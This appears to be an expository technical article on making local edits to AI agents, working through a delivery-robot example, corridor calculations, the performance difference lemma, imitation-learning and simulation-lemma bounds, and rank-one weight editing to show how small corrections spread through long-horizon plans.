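# Local edits to AI agents and their effect on long-horizon planning

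## What a local edit is and where an agent can be edited

A local edit is a deliberate change to one part of an AI agent, with the rest left alone. The part may be a single fact, an entry in the agent's memory, an instruction, the action it takes in one situation, or a small set of the numbers that make up its neural network. People edit agents this way because retraining is expensive and most corrections are small.

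Suppose an agent steers a delivery robot around an office building, and the door to the east stairwell, usually open, was locked this morning. An engineer edits the agent to add this fact, then asks whether the east door is locked. The agent says it is, but when it plans the afternoon round, it still routes the robot through that door.

An edit is "local" if it changes only one part of an agent, though its effects may spread further. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Local Edits, Global Ripples* that, for edits to an agent's instructions, "edit locality does not imply effect locality".

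### Agents, plans and world models

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The state is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next. For a delivery robot, this includes where it stands, which parcels it carries and which doors are locked. The robot's camera shows only part of the state, so the agent has to choose actions using what it sees now and what it has stored from earlier. Its policy is the rule that turns this information into an action. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) write the policy as $p(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t})$, the probability of each action at step $t$ given every observation so far and every earlier action.

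Reward is a number the agent receives after each step, say ten points for a delivered parcel and minus one for every minute on the road. The agent's task is to collect a large total, which can mean accepting a low reward on the next step. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent's actions count. Answering a question about the door takes one step, while a delivery round takes hundreds, and the robot may make the turn that commits it to the east stairwell long before it can see the door.

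A world model is a learned predictor of what follows an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give it the form

$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a),$$

that is, a probability for the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ and the reward $r$, given the current state $s$ and the chosen action $a$; $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. With the robot in front of the east door and "push" as the action, the prediction is either the stairwell or the same bit of corridor. The definition is about function. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) counts a predictor as a world model whether its states are pixels, objects or learned numbers with no obvious meaning. By the same test a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, is mainly a policy.

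An agent with a world model can try out routes without moving. An imagined rollout is a sequence of future states that the model predicts while the robot stands still. PlaNet, the agent that Hafner's team built, shows how rollouts become a plan:

1. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences from a broad distribution, each as long as the planning horizon.
2. It runs the world model forward from the current state along each candidate and adds up the predicted rewards.
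3. It keeps the best candidates, narrows the distribution around them and draws again.
4. After several such rounds it outputs the average of the distribution for the current step, and the agent takes that action.

Then a new observation comes in and the search starts over. Making a new plan during the task from the latest observation is called replanning.

The procedure gives one explanation of what the robot did that afternoon. The engineer's edit may have changed the component that answers questions, while the world model still predicts that pushing the east door leads to the stairwell. Every rollout through the door would then score well, and the planner would pick one. Replanning may not help much, because after the robot pushes and observes that it is still in the corridor, the planner searches again with the same model, which still predicts that the next push will work.

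Some agents use rollouts to train their policy rather than to choose each action. In *Dream to Control* (2019), the policy trains on rollouts that start from states in the agent's past experience and follow the policy's own actions. Correcting such an agent's world model may not change its route until the policy has trained on new rollouts. Many agents built on language models have no separate world model, and the same network that answers questions also writes the plan as text. The question about the door and the request for a route are then two prompts to the same weights, and an edit is not guaranteed to change the response to both.

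The last term is recurrent state, the internal numbers a network carries from one step to the next. If the robot passed the locked door fifty steps ago and wrote nothing down, only these numbers can preserve what it saw. PlaNet computes part of its state from the previous step's values by a fixed rule, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. Hafner and colleagues added this part because a model whose every transition involves chance has trouble remembering anything for long. The recurrent state is easy to confuse with the state of the building, but it may still represent the door as locked after someone has opened it.

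### Where an edit can go

There are seven places where people edit agents. They differ in how long a change lasts.

- Weights that hold a fact or a disposition (a general tendency, such as asking before opening a door). Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, describe certain middle layers of a language model as a kind of lookup: the words that name a subject produce a key, and the layer returns a value that shapes the answer. Editing methods built on this picture change the value for one key. The change lasts until someone edits or retrains those weights, and it applies in every task.
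- Stored memory, the entries an agent saves from one task and retrieves in later ones. An edit lasts until someone deletes the entry or the agent rewrites it. Its influence can last longer. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates propagation, where a stored error affects what the agent does, from reproduction, where that influence ends up in a newly written memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) likewise distinguishes a path through memory updates from one through later questions.
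- Notes and plans written during a task. These last until the next rewrite and usually no longer than the task. The rewrite can undo a correction: *KEEPER* (2026) reproduces an episode in which the agent's note about its own location becomes right and later becomes wrong again. Facts can also change after the agent has first read them. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) the first observation gives the locks on a set of files, and later announcements switch some of them.
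- The world model. A small change here can call for new behavior almost everywhere. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) uses a test with two goals that pay 4 and 2. The first payment drops to 1, nothing else changes, and the best policy is now different across the whole environment. The edit lasts until further training overwrites it.
- The recurrent state. This is probably the shortest-lived edit, since the next observation can wash it out. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) removes that influence on purpose: the edit targets one velocity component of one moving object through a hidden state of 192 numbers, and the model then runs on with no new observations.
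- The policy itself. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) looks for the policy that deviates least from the original while never choosing an action that a safety controller would override. It measures the deviation on the states the repaired policy visits, which may not be the ones the old policy visited. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) edits a robot policy that misreads an instruction, computing the weight change directly from a formula. Both kinds of edit last as long as the weights do.
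- Standing instructions, the text an agent receives at the start of every task. Mao and colleagues divide this text into seven fixed segments, among them planning, tool use and validation, and make each correction by appending an instruction to one segment. It stays in force until someone takes it out, which requires no change to the weights.

If the east door is locked for the afternoon, a note is enough. If builders have bricked it up, the note will have to be written again tomorrow, so the world model or the standing instructions seem like a better place for the edit. The choice also depends on what the planner uses. Only some of the agent's computations use each place, and an edit can affect the route only if the planner uses the edited place.

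### Edit success and the locality score

Researchers have settled on two basic checks for edits to language models. Edit success is the share of target inputs for which the edited agent gives the desired output. The locality score is the share of inputs outside the edit's scope for which the edit leaves the output unchanged.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the first of these an exact form. An edit consists of an input $x_e$ and a wanted output $y_e$, for instance the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and the answer "Boris Johnson". Around it lies a neighborhood $N(x_e, y_e)$ of inputs with the same meaning, such as "Who is the UK PM?". Edit success is the average accuracy of the edited model over the original input and its neighborhood:

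$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{(x'_e,\, y'_e) \in Q} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x'_e) = y'_e\big].$$

$Q$ is the original pair together with its neighborhood, $x'_e$ is one input from $Q$, $y'_e$ is the desired answer to that input, and $\hat{y}(x'_e)$ is the edited model's most likely answer. The term inside the sum is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Their method, MEND, trains small auxiliary networks to make edits. Ordinary training would compute a gradient from the correction, meaning the direction in which to move each weight so that the wanted answer becomes more likely. The auxiliary networks take that gradient and turn it into a more targeted change. Two losses, numbers that training pushes down, specify what "more targeted" means:

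$$L_e = -\log p_{\theta_e}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big).$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights before the edit and $\theta_e$ are the weights after it. $L_e$ is small when the edited model gives the wanted answer to a rephrased question. $L_{loc}$ compares the two models' probabilities over all possible answers to a randomly drawn input $x_{loc}$, such as a question about Messi's team. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when those probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. MEND minimizes $0.1\,L_e + L_{loc}$.

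MEND measures locality as a distance, whereas the locality score is a share. The distance is finer, because it registers a shift in probability even if the top answer stays the same. For evaluation, Mitchell and colleagues use a third measure, drawdown, which is the fall in accuracy, or the rise in the model's error at predicting text, on other data. Drawdown is coarser, because an edit that broke ten correct answers and repaired ten wrong ones would show no drawdown in accuracy, while the locality score would count twenty changes.

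In the delivery round, "Plan a route to the third floor" is not a rephrasing of "Is the east door locked?", so $L_e$ does not train the editor to produce a new route. The random inputs used for $L_{loc}$ are very unlikely to include the route request. If they did, $L_{loc}$ would train the editor to keep the old route, because it penalizes any change on those inputs, even a necessary one. The two losses work well for a fact that stands alone, but neither has a term for what follows from the fact.

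### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) represents a model's knowledge as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, team, Inter Miami). The ripple effect of an edit $\delta$ is the set $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ of further triplets that the model needs to add, change or delete so that its knowledge fits the world after the edit. If Messi changes teams, for example, his league and country of residence may also change. The size of $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France has a high severity because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the city's language, while giving the musician Prince another sibling has a low one. Ripple effects in this sense are desirable, and a model that shows none has failed. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits,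 tests for them and also checks that facts that shouldn't change stay the same.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use the same words for damage. They write the facts in a model after an edit as

$$\mathcal{F}' = \mathcal{F} + \Delta\mathcal{F} + R(\Delta\mathcal{F}),$$

the old facts, plus the requested changes, plus a ripple effect. The last term is a side effect, and "model editing methods aim to eliminate this ripple effect completely". The letter $R$ thus stands for a list of required updates in one paper and for an error to drive to zero in the other. Read literally, the second formula even files Messi's new country of residence under damage, unless someone thought to list it among the requested changes.

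Baser and colleagues continue the confusion by defining ripple effects as unintended changes while citing the 2023 paper for the term. Others have begun to distinguish desired propagation from unwanted side effects. *ChainEdit* (2025) treats them as two dimensions of one phenomenon. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, call them positive and negative ripple effects and measure each with its own rate. The positive rate is the share of facts meant to change that take the correct new value. The negative rate is the share of facts meant to stay the same that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it.

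An intended consequence is a change elsewhere that should follow from the edit, such as the robot taking a new route after a door is locked. If the robot also avoids the west door, that is leakage, a change elsewhere that should not follow from the edit.

Whether a given change is an intended consequence or leakage depends on the world. If the robot carries a key card for the east door, it doesn't need a new route when that door is locked, so a detour would be leakage. When an edit changes a fact about a footballer, researchers can derive the intended consequences from a database using a few logical rules. When it affects a plan, someone has to work out the new correct plan, which may be as hard as the agent's own task.

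### How an edit can spoil a plan

An edit can fail to change the agent's plan as intended, so the robot still heads for the locked door. An edit can also affect behavior it should leave alone. The robot may start avoiding all stairwells, take the lift for every parcel, and finish its round an hour late. A single edit can do both if the robot still plans routes through the locked east door but stops using the west door.

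A single-step test checks the edited agent's next output on fixed inputs. The engineer's question about the east door was a test of this kind, and the agent passed it. A single-step test can catch either failure if its inputs include the right one. A closed-loop test lets the edited agent act and then respond to the states its actions lead to.

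## Estimating how far an edit will travel before making it

A closed-loop test takes time, and a failed run on a real robot can also cause damage. An engineer who knows how good each action is under the old policy can work out part of an edit's effect before testing, using a short formula that relates one changed action to the result of the whole run.

### Value, advantage and discounted visits

An agent's return is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps after the first step is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected return over a whole run for an agent that follows policy $\pi$.

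The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the return it can expect from state $s$ onward. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return if it takes action $a$ in $s$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ from the next step on. The difference between them is the advantage,

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s),$$

which is what the agent gains or loses by departing from its policy once and then going back to it. Finally, the discounted visits to a state count how often the agent is there, with later visits counting for less:

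$$d_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

Let $\pi$ be the policy before an edit and $\pi'$ the policy after it. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved on the way to a new learning algorithm, gives the change in return exactly:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_s d_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a).$$

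(Their version has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because they scale values and visits differently.) The proof uses the fact that, at each step of the edited agent's run, the advantage of its action equals, on average, $r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$. When we multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and sum over the run, every value except that of the starting state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The sum is therefore the edited agent's return minus the old agent's.

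The formula combines the old policy's advantages, which an engineer can estimate from old runs, with the visits of the edited policy, which hasn't run yet.

### The policy improvement theorem

Suppose the edit changes the action in a single state $s^*$, which the agent always recognizes, and changes nothing anywhere else. In every other state the edited agent does what the old policy would do, and the average advantage of the old policy's own choice is zero. Only one term of the sum survives:

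$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = d_{\pi'}(s^*)\, A_\pi(s^*, a').$$

Because discounted visits are never negative, the edit cannot lower the return if the new action $a'$ has an advantage of zero or more, however long the run is and however the agent's path changes. This is a special case of the policy improvement theorem, under which a new policy whose action has a non-negative advantage in every state has a return from every state at least as high as before.

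A row of ten cells makes a good test. The agent starts in cell 1 and always steps right. It gets a reward of 1 on entering cell 10, where the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9 and the reward comes on the ninth step, so the return is $0.9^8 = 0.430$. The value of cell $s$ is $0.9^{9-s}$, which gives 0.590 for cell 4, 0.656 for cell 5 and 0.729 for cell 6.

If we add a shortcut from cell 5 straight to cell 7 and patch the policy to take it, the action value is $0.9 \times V(7) = 0.729$. Subtracting $V(5) = 0.656$ gives an advantage of $0.073$. The agent passes cell 5 once, on its fifth step, which counts as $0.9^4 = 0.656$ discounted visits. The predicted gain is therefore $0.656 \times 0.073 = 0.048$, which matches the actual rise in return from $0.9^8 = 0.430$ to $0.9^7 = 0.478$.

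The same reasoning works for an agent that chooses several things at once, such as a route and a speed. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) derives a variant of the lemma for changing only one component of a policy, using action values for that component alone.

### A patch that passes every single-step test

With the shortcut removed again, a patch to cell 5 makes the agent step left there, so edit success is 100%. The locality score is also 100%, because the agent still steps right in every other cell. But the agent now walks to cell 5 and then moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever, so the return falls from 0.430 to 0.

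This is hard to foresee from the patch's advantage. Stepping left in cell 5 has the action value $0.9 \times V(4) = 0.531$, so the advantage is $0.531 - 0.656 = -0.125$. The old policy visits cell 5 once, with weight 0.656, and multiplying the advantage by this weight gives a predicted loss of 0.082. This equals the loss from a single two-step detour, $0.9^8 - 0.9^{10}$. The prediction would be correct if the agent stepped left once and then went back to the old policy.

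The edited agent is still edited when it returns to cell 5. Its discounted visits are

$$0.9^4 + 0.9^6 + 0.9^8 + \dots = \frac{0.9^4}{1 - 0.9^2} = 3.45,$$

and 3.45 times an advantage of $-0.125$ gives the full loss of 0.430. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on training methods, splits the lemma in a way that fits this example: an estimate from the old policy's visits, plus a correction for how the visits change. Here the estimate is $-0.082$ and the correction is $-0.349$.

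How bad the underestimate gets depends on how firmly the edit changes the action. Kakade and Langford studied new policies that follow the old one most of the time and switch to different actions with probability $\alpha$. They showed that the estimate from old visits is accurate when $\alpha$ is small, with an error that grows like $\alpha^2$. In the corridor, $\alpha$ is the probability that the patched agent steps left in cell 5:

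| Probability of stepping left | Loss predicted from old visits | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 0.272 |
| 1.0 | 0.082 | 0.430 |

Most local edits belong in the last row, since an engineer who corrects an action usually wants the agent to take the new one every time. Kakade and Langford also give a worst-case guarantee for that row, but for the corridor it only limits the loss to 2.33, and the most the agent can lose there is 0.430.

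The engineer can make a tighter estimate for an edit to one state. The edited and unedited agents behave identically until they first reach that state, so the engineer can use old runs to find when the first visit happens. After that, the agent might never return, or it might stay there forever. The discounted visits therefore lie between the weight of the first visit and $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that weight. In the corridor, this puts the loss between 0.082 and 0.82. The range is wide, but the engineer can calculate it before anyone installs the patch.

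The lemma also gives the exact answer from the old policy's visits if they are combined with the new policy's action values. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states it in this form and credits it to Howard's 1960 work as well as to Kakade and Langford. The old agent visits cell 5 once, with weight 0.656. For the edited agent, stepping right there would be worth 0.656 and stepping left is worth 0, so the loss is $0.656 \times 0.656 = 0.430$. To get those action values, someone has to run the edited agent from cell 5 onward, in a simulator if there is one. This is still a closed-loop test, but it is shorter because it starts where the edit first matters.

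With $\gamma = 1$, wasting two steps carries no penalty, so the advantage of stepping left is exactly zero, but the return still falls from 1 to 0. The policy improvement theorem requires either a discount below 1 or a guarantee that every run ends. A step limit provides that guarantee, but the state must then include the number of steps remaining. With a limit of 11 steps, the first step left in cell 5 has an advantage of zero, and the second has an advantage of $-1$ because too few steps remain to make up for it.

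### Leakage over a long run

Suppose that an edit changes 1% of the agent's steps besides the one it targets, and that each such change is fatal to the run. A 10-step run then survives with probability $0.99^{10} = 0.90$ and a 100-step run with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, at the same error rate, the chance drops below one half at 69 steps. An edit with a locality score of 99% can therefore still make most long runs fail.

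Only a large test can rule this out. If test inputs resemble the steps of a run, an edited agent is exactly as likely to get a clean result on 100 inputs as to complete a 100-step run without a fatal change. An agent that survives only 5% of such runs would therefore pass the test 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence, a pass rules out only agents with survival rates below 5%. For a survival rate of 0.90, the leak has to stay near 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 clean inputs.

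The figure of 0.37 depends on the changes being independent. With the rate still at 1% of steps, the share of runs that survive depends on how the changes cluster. If the leakage ruins one task in a hundred completely and doesn't affect the others, 99% of runs survive at any length. If it changes the action in one cell that every 100-step route crosses once, no run survives. The second case seems more worrying for edited agents, because a changed policy goes wrong in particular situations, and many routes pass through the same few doors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlations between errors to bound how far the product of per-step reliabilities can be from the true figure. It also reports that errors at different steps were correlated in runs of up to 50 steps with four models.

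Measurements conflict on whether real agents do better or worse on long tasks than independent errors would predict. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would predict 33.0%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. But an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate declines during a task for every model. Toby Ord had fitted a constant failure rate to agents' results on research-engineering tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he had changed his mind because of Hamilton's analysis.

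Hamilton fitted a curve in which survival to length $t$ is $\exp(-(t/\lambda)^k)$. A constant rate means $k = 1$, and the models cluster around $k = 0.6$. An agent that survives 10 steps with probability 0.90 would then survive 100 with probability 0.67 rather than 0.37. (This is a rough conversion, since the data measure length by how long a task takes a human.)

These results may conflict less than they seem to. The falling accuracy in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* averages over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, and agents there rarely recovered from an error. A declining failure rate describes only the runs that are still going. If some runs go wrong early and others are sound, both trends would appear in the data. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that outcomes tend to be either fine or catastrophic, and it treats independent errors as a useful but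 unconfirmed starting assumption. For an edit, 0.37 should therefore serve as a baseline for measurements and not as a forecast.

Recovery matters at least as much as independence. If the agent repairs nine out of ten leaked changes before they do harm, the fatal rate drops to 0.1% per step, and a 100-step run survives with probability 0.90. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more detailed model, in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs last 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% when a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

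Those numbers are illustrative, and real recovery rates are hard to find. The same team also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover, but it does suggest that having the evidence in view is not enough for them to recover.

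### Bounds from imitation learning

Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert, has the same mathematical problem. Treat the unedited agent as the expert and the edited agent as an imperfect copy. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of steps on which the two agents disagree, measured in the states that the old agent visits. If the test inputs come from old runs, $\epsilon$ is one minus the locality score, with the edited state counted in. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that

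$$C(\pi') \le C(\pi) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the $T$ chances to disagree, and the other from the fact that one disagreement can spoil every later step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the extra cost is at most 1 on a 10-step run and at most 100 on a 100-step run, which is the maximum cost for a run of that length. In the worst case, all the disagreement falls on the first step, so the agent goes wrong there with probability $\epsilon T$ and incurs a cost on all $T$ steps.

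Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound for situations the expert can recover from:

$$C(\pi') \le C(\pi) + u\,T\,\epsilon'.$$

$u$ is the largest extra cost of taking one different action and then following the old policy again. If the old policy recovers within a few steps, $u$ is small and doesn't grow with $T$. The other change is that $\epsilon'$ is the disagreement in states that the *edited* agent visits.

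The corridor shows why that matters. Suppose the agent has 100 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for each step before it reaches cell 10. The old agent passes through cell 5 once and spends most of its time waiting in cell 10, so the patch changes 1% of its steps. The first bound allows an extra cost of 100, and the actual extra cost is 91. The old policy needs only two steps to make up for a step to the left, so $u = 2$. But the edited agent keeps repeating that mistake and is in cell 5 on 48 of its 100 steps, so the second bound is $2 \times 100 \times 0.48 = 96$, only slightly lower than the first.

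For discounted returns, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) derives a similar bound that grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which replaces $T$.

Later work has weakened the case that quadratic growth is inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a policy trained on expert runs can have an error that grows only linearly with the horizon, without further interaction. The result requires a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains the expert, training with the logarithmic loss, and policy parameters shared across time steps. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert didn't get worse with a longer horizon. Because the result depends on how the policy was trained, it doesn't cover a policy that someone has since altered by hand, for which the $T^2\epsilon$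 bound still applies.

### The simulation lemma

An edit to a world model can change the predicted consequences of a policy's actions while leaving the policy the same. The relevant result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their version requires every transition probability and average reward to be close to its true value, and how close depends on the number of states.

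Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the form now in common use. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any fixed policy,

$$\big|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\big| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value in the real environment and $\hat V^\pi$ is the value the model predicts. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ uses the $L_1$ norm: for each state, add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state, then take the largest such sum over all states. It ranges from 0 to 2. The reward error $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in any state's expected reward (the maximum norm).

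Suppose that the rewards are right but the model puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place in every state, so that $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. With a discount of 0.99 the largest possible value is 100, and the bound allows an error of 99. Lobel and Parr found that the standard proof counts misplaced probability again and again, even after all of it has gone astray. They replaced the bound with

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

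which allows an error of about 50 in the same example, and they constructed a pair of environments that reaches it. In that pair, the transition error acts like an extra 1% chance per step of dropping into a state with no reward, which is the fatal leakage of the 100-step run in another form.

The bound doubles if the agent replans, because two errors can add up. A planner picks the policy that looks best in the model, which may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the chosen one. In the example, the doubled bound is again nearly 100.

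For a local edit, the norm is the main weakness. If the robot's model is right everywhere except at the east door, where it predicts the stairwell with certainty but the door is locked, $\epsilon_T$ is already 2, its maximum. The lemma then gives the same bound as for a model that is wrong about everything. Correcting the door lowers $\epsilon_T$ only if no other prediction has an equally large error.

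A version of the performance difference lemma handles this better. The course notes *Approximate Planning* distinguish three versions of it, one of which compares the same policy in two different environments. With correct rewards it takes the form

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\;\gamma \sum_{s'} \big(\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,\hat V^\pi(s').$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ counts the real discounted visits in which the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. An error at the east door matters in proportion to how often the robot pushes that door and how much more the model values the stairwell than the corridor. This gives a usable estimate for a fixed policy. The effect is harder to estimate for a planner, because it may respond to the correction by choosing a route through states where the model is also wrong.

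### Shared weights, partial observation and memory

The policy improvement theorem covers an edit that changes the agent's action in one state it recognizes and leaves its actions in all other states unchanged. Few agents built on neural networks allow such an edit.

Their policy is not a table with one entry per state. The same weights produce the actions in all states, and moving them to fix one action moves others too. The lemma still holds, but the other terms in the sum are no longer zero:

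$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = d_{\pi'}(s^*)\,A_\pi(s^*,a') + \sum_{s \ne s^*} d_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

The second term, leakage, can outweigh the benefit of a good edit even if each change is rare. A shortcut that saves one step in a corridor with a discount of 0.9 raises the return by 11%. If the same edit gives every other step a 1% chance of ending the run, the gain disappears once the route has 11 other steps. Shared weights also let Foster and colleagues remove a factor of the horizon from their bound, because a policy with shared weights learns from every step at once. This helps an agent during training but does not limit how far a later edit spreads.

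Under partial observation, the robot's camera may show the same picture at the east and west doors, so an edit to the action at one door also changes the action at the other. The engineer can average the advantage over the two doors, but the average depends on how often the robot visits each, which the edit can change. Suppose the new action gains 1 at the east door and loses 5 at the west door, and that before the edit, 90% of the robot's visits were to the east door. The average advantage is then $0.9 - 0.5 = +0.4$. If the edited robot visits the two doors equally often, the average is $-2$.

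*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) states the lemma in terms of observations, which requires assuming that the mix of hidden states behind each observation doesn't depend on the new policy. The assumption holds in that paper's setting, where the agent's predictions don't affect which case comes next. A robot moving through a building, however, does affect which state comes next. Kearns and Singh assume that the agent observes the full state.

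An agent with memory can return to the same place in a different state. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes long-horizon agents as non-Markovian, meaning that their next decision depends on stored history as well as on the present situation. The lemma and the theorem hold again if the state includes the whole history. But an agent with a complete record is never in the same state twice, so old runs contain no second example from which to estimate an advantage. The edit also changes what the agent writes down, so when the edited agent reaches a familiar corridor, its notes may be unlike any the old agent had.

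Such notes can make later steps worse. Wang and colleagues report that Sinha and colleagues lowered a model's accuracy on later steps by planting wrong outputs in its history (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025). Wang and colleagues also cite a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose changes to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed attempt. The coding figures are weaker evidence, because failed attempts are more common on hard problems. Still, a leaked change that gets into memory probably raises the error rate in later steps, which makes a fixed rate of 1% too optimistic.

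Memory can also have the opposite effect. An agent that remembers being in cell 4 a moment ago could detect that it is going in circles and try something else, which the memoryless agent in the corridor cannot do.

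## Editing a fact or a disposition in a language model's weights

If the same language model answers an agent's questions and writes its plans, changing the model's weights looks like the most direct way to correct it. The correction then applies in every task, without anyone retrieving a note or repeating an instruction. A correction to the model's answers might also carry over to its plans, since both could draw on the same weights. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of carryover on facts about people, companies and places, using questions whose answers depend on several facts.

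### Rewriting one association

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from 2022, is the standard locate-and-edit method: it picks out a layer that holds a fact and rewrites the fact there. It relies on the picture of a middle layer as a lookup from keys to values. To make a model complete "The east door is" with "locked", an engineer would:

1. Choose a layer, usually by causal tracing, which estimates how much the internal state at each layer contributes to the old answer.
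2. Run the model on text that names the subject, "the east door", and record the numbers that enter the layer's output matrix $W$ at the subject's last token. These numbers are the key $k^*$.
3. Find a value $v^*$, an output of $W$ that leads the model to continue with "locked".
4. Change $W$ so that it turns $k^*$ into $v^*$, while disturbing its output for other keys as little as possible.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the formula for the last step, which in one line is

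$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

The columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of ordinary text. Among all changes that get $k^*$ exactly right, this one has the smallest norm, where the norm is the total squared change in $W$'s outputs over the sampled keys. The edit needs no training run on $W$. (The robot-policy edit in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* also comes from a formula.)

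Multiplying the change by some other key $k$ shows what happens to everything else in the layer. The output for $k$ moves by $s(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*)$, where

$$s(k) = \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}.$$

Every other key receives some share of the same correction. Suppose the sample contains the key $(1,0)$ four times and $(0,1)$ once, and the new key is $(1,1)$. Because the new key is the sum of the other two, their shares must add up to 1. An even split would give a total squared disturbance of $5 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$. The formula gives the common key a share of 0.2 and the rare key 0.8, which reduces the total to $4 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.80$.

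The share $s(k)$ determines both how well the edit carries over to rephrased questions and how much it leaks into other facts. The edit strongly affects any question whose key has a share near 1, whether that is a rephrased question about the east door, as intended, or a question about the west door, whose answer should stay the same. The formula has no term for routes or anything else that follows from a locked door. Later methods keep the basic idea. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once, and AlphaEdit projects the change so that it interferes less with knowledge the engineer wants to keep.

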